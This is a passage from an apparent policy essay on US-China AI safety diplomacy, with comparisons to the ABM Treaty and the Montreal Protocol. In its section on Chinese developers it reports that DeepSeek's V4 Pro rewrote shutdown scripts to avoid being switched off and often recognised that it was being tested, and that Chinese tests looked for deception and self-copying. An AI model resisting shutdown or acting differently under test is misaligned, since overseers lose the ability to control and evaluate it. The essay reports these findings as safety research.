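China's official position has changed since then. In 2024 Wasil and Durgin noted that China had not announced a safety institute. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself the counterpart of the British and American institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A new safety working group at China's standards body first met in March 2026, and its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for countries to explore recognising each other's test results, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* reports. In July, Xi told a conference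 in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. By September the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, according to the same newsletter series.

American policy has changed direction twice. The Trump administration initially avoided the word "safety", but in June 2026 it issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Xiao sees these and Xi's speech as signs that the two governments are converging.

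There is some evidence against convergence. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after meetings around the same Shanghai conference, concluded that Chinese authorities were still mainly concerned with keeping AI output within the state's content rules, and that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. Thorbecke reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that studies AI safety, thinks official concern has shifted from what AI systems say to what they do. Both could be right if new worries have appeared in speeches and draft standards but have not yet changed the regulators' daily work.

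### What Chinese developers do about safety

In July 2025 the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, one of the broadest sets of safety tests from either country. It evaluated 18 models (nine American, eight Chinese and one French) for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception by the model, AI research that escapes human control, self-copying, and collusion between AI systems.

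The laboratory sorted the results into three zones. Green means developers can release a model and keep monitoring it, yellow means they should strengthen safeguards and restrict release, and red means they should halt development or release. No model reached red, and none reached yellow for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. Most reached yellow for manipulation, and some models designed to reason at length reached it for self-copying or deception. The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical weapons, and it did not assign a zone for collusion.

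All 18 models are now out of date, so the results are weak evidence of present dangers. They are better evidence of Chinese thinking, because they show that any American who believed in 2025 that nobody in China took loss of control seriously was wrong. The Shanghai researchers were looking for many of the same dangers as the network of safety institutes, which had met without China eight months before the tests came out, and they used British testing software for part of the work.

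Chinese companies also test less openly than the leading American ones. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the previous year, according to a 2026 count by Concordia AI, which Thorbecke cites. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted models instead of companies. Of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies since 2021, it found that 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

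The two counts are compatible, because a company that published results for one important model and nothing for 50 minor ones would be a success in Concordia AI's count and mostly a failure in SemiAnalysis's. Neither count measures how much testing companies do in private. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies across countries and ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. It also gives failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, so nationality is a poor guide to which companies fail.

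DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, has recently become more open. It paid Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model, but had no say over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest models in all five areas tested. However, the model rewrote shutdown scripts, which prevented testers from switching it off, in 40% of the relevant cases without added safeguards and 12% with them. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so these percentages may not predict what it would do in ordinary use.

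On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and on how it will approve releases, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy sorts new models into three tiers. The lowest is for models weaker than the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download), the middle is for models that match or beat it, and the highest is for models that match the frontier. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve open releases from the upper two tiers, according to Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

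The weakness of this scheme is that a model's tier depends on what other companies release. If another company releases a more dangerous open model, a DeepSeek model that is slightly less dangerous drops into the lowest tier, and DeepSeek can release it without the committee's approval. Still, an American negotiator who had read the policy could raise this problem, which would be more useful than discussing whether DeepSeek cares about safety.

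Accurate information about China would therefore correct some American fears and confirm others, so it could raise or lower p in the payoff example. Chinese officials who studied American practice would also get a mixed picture, since they would find detailed testing by several companies but a president reluctant to add guardrails.

### Confidence in a rival's understanding

Much of what one government learns about a rival's safeguards comes from the rival itself, which has reasons to exaggerate. Sheehan accepts this but argues that dialogue can still be useful, because it builds confidence that the other side understands the technology and its risks, even without trust in its intentions.

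Suppose Chinese officials say they take a certain risk very seriously. The Americans can't rely on that statement, but over several hours they can ask how China tests a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Officials whose experts have worked on the problem will be able to describe failed attempts and choices they regret, while those who have never considered it will return to general principles. Sheehan thinks the difference often becomes "abundantly clear".

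That knowledge helps predict what the other government will do. A state that understands how a model could escape its operators, and that would suffer if one did, has its own reasons to prevent it. Sheehan cautions that understanding doesn't guarantee action and has to be combined with an analysis of the rival's interests.

The argument works well for dangers that both countries want to avoid, such as an escaped model or a terrorist with a pathogen. It is much weaker for military AI, where a rival who understands the technology better may be more dangerous. It also depends on sending people who can answer the questions, and one complaint about the Geneva talks was a lack of such people.

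### Expert communities and the Singapore Consensus

Few senior officials could hold such a conversation without expert help, so experts have a large role in the mutual-understanding explanation. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of experts who share values, a policy aim, standards for judging evidence and beliefs about what causes a problem. Such a community can change what governments do if its members advise officials in several countries and give them the same diagnosis.

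The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the clearest attempt to build one for AI. They bring together prominent scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In 2023 the participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define "red lines" and be able to shut down any system that crossed one. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024 they named specific red lines, such as a system copying itself without permission or deceiving its regulators.

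These scientists agree on the problem and on a policy aim, but neither government has imposed the spending rule or the shutdown rule. Scientists who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risk are also already more worried about it than most of their colleagues.

A broader group meets in Singapore, whose government hosted conferences on AI safety research in 2025 and 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as researchers from CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. The list of contributors includes nobody from the US government or from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make some of China's strongest models.

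The contributors agreed on research priorities in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Their goals include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving each agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. For each principle, it describes the relevant rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, so readers on each side can learn what safeguards the other has.

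The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda and explicitly not a policy document, and research priorities are much easier to agree on than concessions. It does show that American and Chinese experts can write a detailed text together despite differences in language and vocabulary, so participants can resolve differences in meaning when they want to.

Smaller meetings continue in private. According to Thorbecke, Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial dialogues since 2023, and officials attend some of them in a private capacity ("Track 1.5"). Xiao, who has observed such talks, says they have covered loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and what terms mean. Xiao also warns that direct contact has become harder, and that researchers need to know that taking part won't make later travel harder or harm the institutions and companies they represent.

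Experts can't safely share everything they know. Bengio and colleagues think that exchanging much safety research often benefits everyone and gives away little or no competitive advantage. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, because a company could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, and research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. This rule is sensible, but nobody can yet measure safety or capability that precisely. RAND suggests starting with less technical subjects such as incident reporting, which China's AI regulations already required in early 2025 while Americans were still debating it.

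### Missile defences and the ABM Treaty

Defences against nuclear missiles provide the best historical evidence that knowledge can influence rival governments. In the early 1960s Soviet leaders saw no reason to limit these defences, because they protect people and kill nobody. Many American scientists and strategists had come to believe that limits were needed. If one country could shoot down some of its rival's missiles, the rival would build more to get through, and both would spend heavily without becoming safer. In a crisis, defences might even encourage a first strike, because the attacker's defences would have to stop only the missiles that its strike had missed.

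This argument reached Soviet scientists partly through the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957. At a conference in India in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defences, but most of the Soviet participants were unconvinced.

In June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained that the United States would respond to Soviet missile defences by adding missiles. Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was immoral. Yet in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors each.

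Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that an American epistemic community first persuaded its own government of the idea of nuclear arms control, then helped spread it to Moscow through contacts such as Pugwash. Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows the Soviet scientists who took the argument home. So few people made decisions in Moscow that a scientist with access to them could have great influence, but only if those leaders were willing to listen. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the leadership in July 1967 to recommend a moratorium on missile defences, but did not persuade them.

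Rivalry can explain much of the same history. At the time of Glassboro, the Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow and the United States had not started one, so the Soviets would have given up more under a ban. That September, the Johnson administration announced a system of its own. In June 1968, a few days after the Senate voted to fund it, Moscow said it was ready to talk. Soviet leaders now had reason to fear that the United States would use its technology to win a race to build defences.

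Fear of losing doesn't fully explain the ABM Treaty, because the Soviets could have responded by building faster. The argument against missile defences gave them a reason to prefer a limit on both sides. But some Soviet scientists knew this argument four years before their government agreed to talk, and the most important change over those years was in American spending. The treaty is therefore good evidence that shared knowledge can shape an agreement, but weaker evidence that it can produce one.

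At Glassboro, the Soviets already knew what the Americans wanted and why. They later accepted a different account of how the weapons affected their own security. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a shared conclusion that a race endangers even the winner. That would reduce the value of racing alone, whatever either country thought of the other's intentions.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has also given a rival knowledge without asking for anything in return. In the early 1960s it began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. A Soviet officer acting alone could also start a war, so Washington wanted the Soviets to have similar protection. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the American approach in a public speech. RAND credits the sharing partly to a history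 of contact between American and Soviet specialists.

The United States did not give the same help to China or Pakistan. RAND says circumstances tended to favour sharing in both cases, and blames the lack of earlier contact. If so, talks between AI experts are worth holding even when they produce no immediate results, because they make it possible to share a safeguard later.

Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of contact. The Soviet arsenal was also by far the most dangerous to Americans, which gave them a stronger reason to help. RAND itself mentions another obstacle in Pakistan's case, which was American officials' fear that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and could increase the overall danger. The same could happen with AI if making a model more controllable led an army to use it in weapons.

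The locks show that rivals can share a safety method while still competing. But sharing it required no agreement, inspections or limit on the number of weapons. For AI, the comparison supports exchanges of testing and security methods, but has little bearing on whether the two countries could restrict what they build.

### Conflict, cheap talk and influence

Better understanding may reveal that the two countries want incompatible things. If racing alone is worth 4, as in the original prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing at every value of p, so perfect information about its rival would not change its choice. In some models of a race, developers take fewer precautions when they learn that a rival is close behind. If Chinese leaders want enough chips to catch up and American leaders want to prevent them from catching up, years of discussion will only make the conflict clearer.

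Defenders of the mutual understanding explanation can reply that rival states are in conflict on some subjects but not others. Officials who know precisely where they disagree can stop arguing about chips and work on pathogens instead. That is a good reason to hold talks, but it implies that a lack of understanding isn't what prevents cooperation on the subjects in conflict.

In 1990 the mathematician Robert Aumann set out a precise argument for why a promise to cooperate can carry no information. Under the revised payoffs, a government that intends to race still wants its rival to hold back, because racing alone is worth 2.5 and racing together is worth 2. It will therefore promise restraint whether or not it means it, so its rival learns nothing from the promise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Beijing to behave in roughly this way. In *How Trump Should Approach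 AI Talks With China*, he argues that China will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports putting AI on the leaders' agenda, but calls scepticism about official talks appropriate.

Sheehan's argument avoids part of this problem, since a government can fake a promise more easily than years of technical work. Actions that have a downside for whoever takes them are even better evidence. DeepSeek accepted some embarrassment when it let an outside group publish the finding that its model had resisted shutdown, which a company interested only in appearances would have had less reason to do. A government could send a similar signal by publishing its own test failures. Neither kind of evidence shows what a state would do if it saw a chance to take a decisive lead.

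Experts may also agree with one another but have no influence at home. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities know most about the dangers of frontier AI but governments make the decisions. Xiao supports these dialogues but concedes that the main obstacles to cooperation on misuse by criminals and terrorists are "less technical than political", because experts are already discussing many of the technical questions. If the experts already understand each other, more meetings among them won't remove these political obstacles.

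Chinese experts may be closer to officials than they appear. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Lab, sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and chairs the new safety working group at China's standards body. CAICT, which advises the industry ministry, also sent contributors to Singapore. An idea that Chinese experts accept abroad could reach a national standard fairly quickly, although a standard for companies would fall far short of a decision by Xi to limit China's AI development. In Washington, company experts can reach officials easily, but a new president can discard the resulting policies, as Trump did with Biden's executive order.

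The largest weakness in the case is that nobody has shown that a misunderstanding prevented an AI agreement. At Geneva, confusion about the purpose of the talks may have wasted a day, but both delegations understood the dispute over chips. The nuclear statement is a closer example, because China at first declined the principle and accepted it a year later. But nobody outside the Chinese government has shown that it did so because it had learned something.

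## How to tell the explanations apart: the ozone agreement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, and the agreement fits all three explanations. Scientists had reported a frightening hole in the ozone layer two years earlier, the chemicals mattered little to the balance of power, and experts had spent more than a decade persuading governments that there was a problem.

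### Why historical analogies mislead

Scholars have used the institutions that govern civil aviation, assess climate science, run particle physics and set financial standards as precedents for an agreement on AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). These institutions are well known because they survived, and few people remember the negotiations that collapsed, even if they began with the same kind of disaster or expert meeting.

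This makes causes look more powerful than they are. Suppose that 30 disasters occur and a treaty follows six of them. Someone who studies only the six treaties will find a disaster before every one and conclude that disasters produce treaties, although no treaty followed the other 24 disasters. It would also help to know how often governments sign treaties in comparable periods without a disaster. If they also do so in one period out of five, the disasters made no difference.

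People can also remember past cooperation as better than it was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that one scholar contrasted today's disagreement about AI risk with what the scholar described as a unified response to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. But in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, and by 1949 the Soviets had tested their own bomb.

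Coincidence is another problem, because almost any treaty has a crisis before it. Suppose alarming events in some field happen at random, once every two years on average, and have no effect on diplomacy. The chance that at least one happens in the two years before a given treaty is still 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For the three years before, it is about 78%.

Several possible causes also coincided, so we can't tell from this agreement alone which mattered most. Between 1985 and 1987, scientists reported the ozone hole, American companies made progress on substitute chemicals, and a lawsuit gave American regulators a deadline. Relations between the superpowers were improving too, and they signed the INF Treaty on missiles less than three months after the Montreal meeting.

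### What each explanation predicts

A fairer test is to write down what each explanation predicts before looking at what happened, including what would count against it.

| | Visible harm | Strategic rivalry | Mutual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Talks stall until people see a harm and know its cause | States agree once a limit hardly affects their competitive positions | States agree after their experts reach the same diagnosis |
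| First mover | The state that has suffered most or is most exposed | The state with least to lose to its competitors | The state whose officials listen most to the experts |
| Content | Strict limits on whatever caused the harm | Exemptions for anything of military value | Limits that follow expert advice and change with the evidence |
| Hardest case to explain | Visible harm, but no agreement | Little rivalry, but no agreement | A shared diagnosis, but no agreement |

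The predictions sometimes overlap. For example, a state with little to lose from a treaty might also have the best scientists, so its early support would fit two explanations.

### The hole, the treaty and the proof

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics, because they weren't flammable or poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there, which sets off a chain of reactions that destroys ozone. Less ozone would mean more ultraviolet radiation at ground level and more skin cancer.

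| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention on ozone research and monitoring |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the hole over Antarctica |
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA set up, ties the hole to CFCs |

People often tell this story as if the proof came before the agreement. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI institution, says that scientists discovered CFCs were creating a hole and that the international community then agreed to phase them out. Even *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), a detailed legal study, lists the 1988 panel among the findings that prepared the way for the treaty negotiations, although governments had adopted the treaty in 1987. A chronology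 from the WMO, the United Nations weather agency, lists the start of the panel's assessment alongside the protocol, and the proof that human-made chemicals caused the hole in the next entry.

Governments had also set the timetable before the ozone hole was made public. The Vienna Convention contained no controls on CFCs because governments couldn't agree on any, but its final act called for scientific and economic workshops, followed by new negotiations aimed at a protocol in 1987 "if possible". Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that the paper reporting the hole appeared two months after the convention. Governments then agreed the protocol in 1987, as planned.

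On a strict reading, the visible-harm explanation fails its timing test. People could see the ozone hole, at least on a satellite map, but scientists had not yet established its cause, and the cancers that worried officials were forecasts. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, titled a newspaper article about the treaty "Acting Before the Disaster".

The hole may still have made the treaty stronger. In *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, the Los Angeles Times report on the signing, Rowland said that "the hole changed everything" because it convinced governments there was a problem. Ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984, which was much more dramatic than any result from a computer model. Sunstein agrees that the discovery transformed the politics. However, when Secretary of State George Shultz defended the American position in a June 1987 letter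 to the attorney general, he cited the growing scientific consensus and did not mention the hole.

The visible-harm explanation fails more clearly to account for which countries acted first. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before the paper reporting the ozone hole, and American consumers had already cut their purchases of sprays by more than half. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed international controls in 1983, according to documents cited in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994).

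Robert Reinstein, another American negotiator, gives a reason that might reconcile the prediction with the evidence. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' recollections, he says the Nordic countries and New Zealand were especially concerned because ozone loss was greatest near the poles. But Sprinz and Vaahtoranta point out that this pattern became evident only after the protocol. Reinstein may have been remembering a reason that people learned later.

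The treaty's content fits the visible-harm explanation better. It put a real limit on an industry by freezing consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels and then requiring industrial countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. On the ladder of cooperation used for AI, it ranks well above the warning agreements that followed Cuba and Chernobyl. Montreal is therefore good evidence that governments can accept limits before anyone has proved what caused a harm, though they were certainly alarmed.

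### Costs, vulnerability and the American figures

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta explain countries' positions by how vulnerable each country was to environmental damage and how much it would have to spend, relative to the size of its economy, to reduce the pollution. Their explanation doesn't refer to rivalry or expert networks. Vulnerable countries with low costs should be "pushers" for a strict treaty, and less vulnerable countries with high costs should be "draggers". Vulnerable countries with high costs are "intermediates", and less vulnerable countries with low costs are "bystanders".

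*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta 2002), a later restatement of the theory, reports that these predictions were largely right for ozone. Countries also became more willing to accept strict rules as the costs fell. The theory did worse on acid rain in Europe, where it explained the pushers well but most of the other countries did little. Even for ozone, it misclassified two important countries. It classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations.

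Sunstein also attributes the treaty to national self-interest, but thinks the United States got an exceptionally good deal. The table combines American officials' estimates from the time, in 1985 dollars, with the ozone loss they expected.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | None | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Benefit to the United States | None | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
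| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these figures, the United States would gain about $65 for each dollar it spent on cuts even if no other country made any, and about $170 with the treaty. Acting alone would mostly delay the damage, because ozone loss by 2100 would be almost as bad as with no controls. The United States therefore wanted other countries to join but had good reason to cut its own emissions whatever they did. This is why Sunstein says the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the United States.

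The figures leave out the case where the United States might be tempted to cheat, in which every other country cuts and it doesn't. But its own cuts were expected to cost only $21 billion, so they would be worthwhile if the extra protection they gave Americans was worth more than that. The incentive to cheat was probably small.

The general conclusion is more reliable than the exact numbers. The American projections run to 2165 and include more than five million American deaths from skin cancer without controls, compared with about 200,000 if CFC use were halved. A rough global estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, put the net benefit at about $900 billion by 2060, much less than American officials expected for the United States alone. The two estimates cover different periods and use different assumptions, but the treaty is well worth its cost in both.

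This arithmetic may or may not have caused American support. A participant in the debate called a study by the president's economic advisers "a major break", and the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) also credits the White House analysis with helping settle the dispute between departments. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, was unconvinced by the lesson Sunstein drew from this for climate policy.

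The dates suggest that the White House study played a smaller role. In November 1986, the State Department authorised its delegation to seek a freeze and then deep cuts. The economists were not due to present their analysis to the cabinet-level Domestic Policy Council until June 1987, according to Benedick's (1987) briefing, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. By then several departments were trying to weaken the American position, so the study probably helped to protect an existing policy. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been analysing the problem for more than two years, and its estimates could have had an earlier influence.

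American officials also feared having to regulate alone. A court order required the EPA to decide whether to propose further controls on CFCs, and bills in Congress would have cut their use in the United States by up to 95%. Benedick described unilateral controls as the worst possible outcome for American industry. A treaty would at least impose similar costs on foreign competitors.

### What the experts changed

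Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits the ozone agreement mainly to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. The evidence includes more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) is based. Members of the network gathered data, took it to governments and manufacturers, and in some cases gained control of decision-making channels.

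Haas thinks their influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest CFC producer, mattered most. Once the biggest government and the biggest company in the field had changed position, the others faced a different situation, whatever they thought of the science. This is more plausible than the claim that every government had to be persuaded separately.

The mutual-understanding explanation passes several tests here. Governments held their workshops and received a large international assessment in 1986, and negotiations on the protocol began that December. The United States, which had strong atmospheric research, was among the first to act. The treaty required regular scientific reviews and let governments tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990, after the evidence had improved, they agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000.

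Shared evidence did not produce agreement by itself, though. European governments could read the same papers as the Americans, but for years they called the science speculative and accused Washington of "scare-mongering". Britain's resistance followed the interests of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large CFC producer and exporter that did not yet have substitutes. ICI later changed sides after seeing commercial opportunities in them. It's hard to tell a failure to understand the science from a refusal to accept expensive conclusions, so defenders of the mutual understanding explanation can still argue that Europe lacked understanding.

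Like the ozone agreement, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, rested on a scientific consensus, but the United States refused to ratify it. Sunstein attributes the difference in outcome mainly to perceived costs, since influential studies found that Kyoto would cost Americans more than they would gain from it. Other economists disputed those studies. Still, cooperation seems to have failed despite a shared diagnosis, so expert agreement is not sufficient.

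Companies' ability to develop alternatives may have mattered more than persuasion. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) only partly accepts the usual view that governments set rules and companies then invented what the rules required. DuPont supported a freeze on CFCs in 1986, after American producers had made progress on substitutes. A strict treaty would create a world market for these substitutes, and American companies expected to do well in it.

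But the substitutes were not ready when governments signed. DuPont said in September 1987 that it would need another five to seven years to begin producing them, and that they would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. It also denied any imminent hazard. Shultz believed existing alternatives could cover the first 20% cut, while the next 30% would need new products. He wanted a fixed schedule to encourage companies to develop them. Governments therefore set limits that industry could already partly meet, and relied on the treaty to bring about the substitutes needed for the rest.

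### A rivalry between allies

Although the United States and the Soviet Union both joined, the Montreal Protocol is a weak test of whether rivalry prevents cooperation. The United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90% of world production and use of the chemicals. The main dispute was between the United States and its European allies, and Reinstein remembers the Soviet delegates as "pretty quiet".

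The Soviets did care about their share of CFC consumption. In December 1986, they proposed capping world production of CFCs and dividing consumption among countries by population (UNEP, *USSR Proposal for Article II*). The Soviet Union had more people than the United States and used far less, so this formula would have put much more pressure on the Americans. The treaty instead measured cuts from each country's own 1986 level of use, and it let the Soviets complete factories already under construction.

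The strategic-rivalry explanation works best for halons, chemicals related to CFCs that put out fires in aircraft cockpits. They destroy ozone very effectively, but both superpowers wanted them for military aircraft. An American policy paper from May 1987 records support for including halons in the treaty without reducing them, because of their use in defence. The final text froze halons from 1992 while CFCs had to fall by half, so the weakest rule applied to the chemicals with the most obvious military value. A lack of good substitutes may also have contributed, and since both superpowers wanted the same exemption, neither had to fear that the other would gain from it.

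The explanation has more trouble accounting for the quarrel between allies. Americans and Europeans had no reason to fear each other's armies, yet they failed to agree on controls for years. At one point they disagreed over whether to limit production or consumption. Europe exported about 40% of its output, so under a limit on production alone, European companies could have cut exports and kept supplying their own customers, leaving importing countries short. Reinstein and a European official worked out a compromise over dinner that limited both, then asked a Swedish delegate to propose it because neither had permission to.

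Commercial competition, as well as strategic rivalry, can therefore stop states from agreeing. If the explanation includes both, it passes this test too and accounts well for the order in which the United States and Britain moved. But it is then hard to distinguish from the simpler claim, made by Sprinz and Vaahtoranta and by Sunstein, that states sign treaties when the benefits to them exceed the costs.

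### What carries over to AI

The most transferable lesson comes from the Vienna Convention, which showed that governments can agree on joint research, a place to negotiate and a date for further talks even when they can't agree on controls. When the paper reporting the ozone hole appeared, governments didn't have to spend months arranging a first meeting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar suggestion for cooperation on AI safety research, and attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to a clear scientific consensus. Governments signed the protocol in 1987 without proof that CFCs caused the hole, which suggests that the consensus didn't need to be complete.

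Substitutes are much harder to find for AI. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a government that gives up a frontier model because the model can find flaws in software also gives up the ability to repair them. If companies could build models that were equally useful and much safer, a limit on the dangerous kind would be more like the limit on CFCs. DuPont could also hope to sell the replacement for CFCs, whereas a cap on the size of training runs would give the leading AI companies nothing comparable to sell.

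The benefits of acting alone are less certain for AI too. An American ban on spray cans protected Americans a little even when Europeans kept using them. A limit on American AI would reduce the danger from American models, but it could also let China take the lead, and a dangerous Chinese model might still harm people in the United States.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was measured in tonnes. A country's consumption was its production plus imports, minus exports and any amount it destroyed, and a small number of companies made most of the chemicals. American officials who opposed the treaty demanded mandatory verification, but Benedick advised against making it a condition of joining. His advice was reasonable because countries had little incentive to cheat and would gain no military advantage from it. A tonne of a given CFC also does as much damage next year as it does now. Governments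 could count AI chips, but the same chips will train a more capable model as methods improve.

The military exception in 1987 covered one family of chemicals, and governments could agree on everything else. Military uses of AI depend on many of the same models and chips as civilian uses, so a similar exception could leave most of the danger outside the agreement.

The Montreal Protocol also set trade penalties for countries that stayed out. Members would stop trading the chemicals with those countries and could restrict products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. According to Reinstein, this was meant to show countries such as South Korea that they wouldn't profit by undercutting members with cheaper goods, and members never had to impose the restrictions. The United States and China could use their markets and chip industries in the same way to bring other countries into an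 AI agreement. But trade penalties would be far less useful between the two, since each can retaliate and both already restrict trade with the other for other reasons.

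## What the events of 2026 show

The ozone agreement mainly settled a dispute between allies, over chemicals that mattered little to the balance of power. In 2026 the two leading AI rivals discussed AI itself and held another official dialogue on it, more than two years after the Geneva talks. But by early December they had agreed on nothing more demanding than a warning channel. The year's events are therefore good evidence about what gets rivals to talk, but much weaker evidence about what would make them accept limits.

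| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public |
| 24 April | A US Treasury official says AI will be on the agenda in Beijing |
| 13–15 May | Trump visits Beijing |
| June | Washington restricts foreign access to Anthropic's models, and Trump signs an executive order on AI security |
| July | Xi says in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control |
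| 20 September | American and Chinese trade negotiators discuss AI in New York |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington, and the two governments announce a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 16 November | Washington tightens its chip controls |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit

Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown software weaknesses. An attacker who learns of such a weakness can use it until it is repaired. Geopolitechs reported that most of the weaknesses were still unrepaired, and that Mythos might also be able to combine weaknesses quickly into a working attack. Singapore's cybersecurity agency told critical infrastructure operators to have their boards reassess the danger.

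Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so they could strengthen their own systems. This programme, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A Chinese hospital could have used Mythos to protect its patients' records, but anyone with access could also have used it to look for ways into American hospitals' computer systems.

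Mythos had shown that a disaster was possible without causing one. Most outsiders had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could not publish many details while the weaknesses were still unfixed.

On 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, a US Treasury official told reporters that Trump and Xi would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. The Chinese government was more guarded, and when a reporter asked on 7 May who would lead the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry said it had no information.

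After the summit, the Americans said less in writing than the Chinese. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but not AI. Bessent told reporters that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Fudan University (2026) welcomed the summit for bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks.

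The White House may have thought the dialogue too vague to list, or may not have wanted to advertise cooperation on AI with a country it was accusing of theft. Before the visit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Washington had also sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces.

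### What Washington did first

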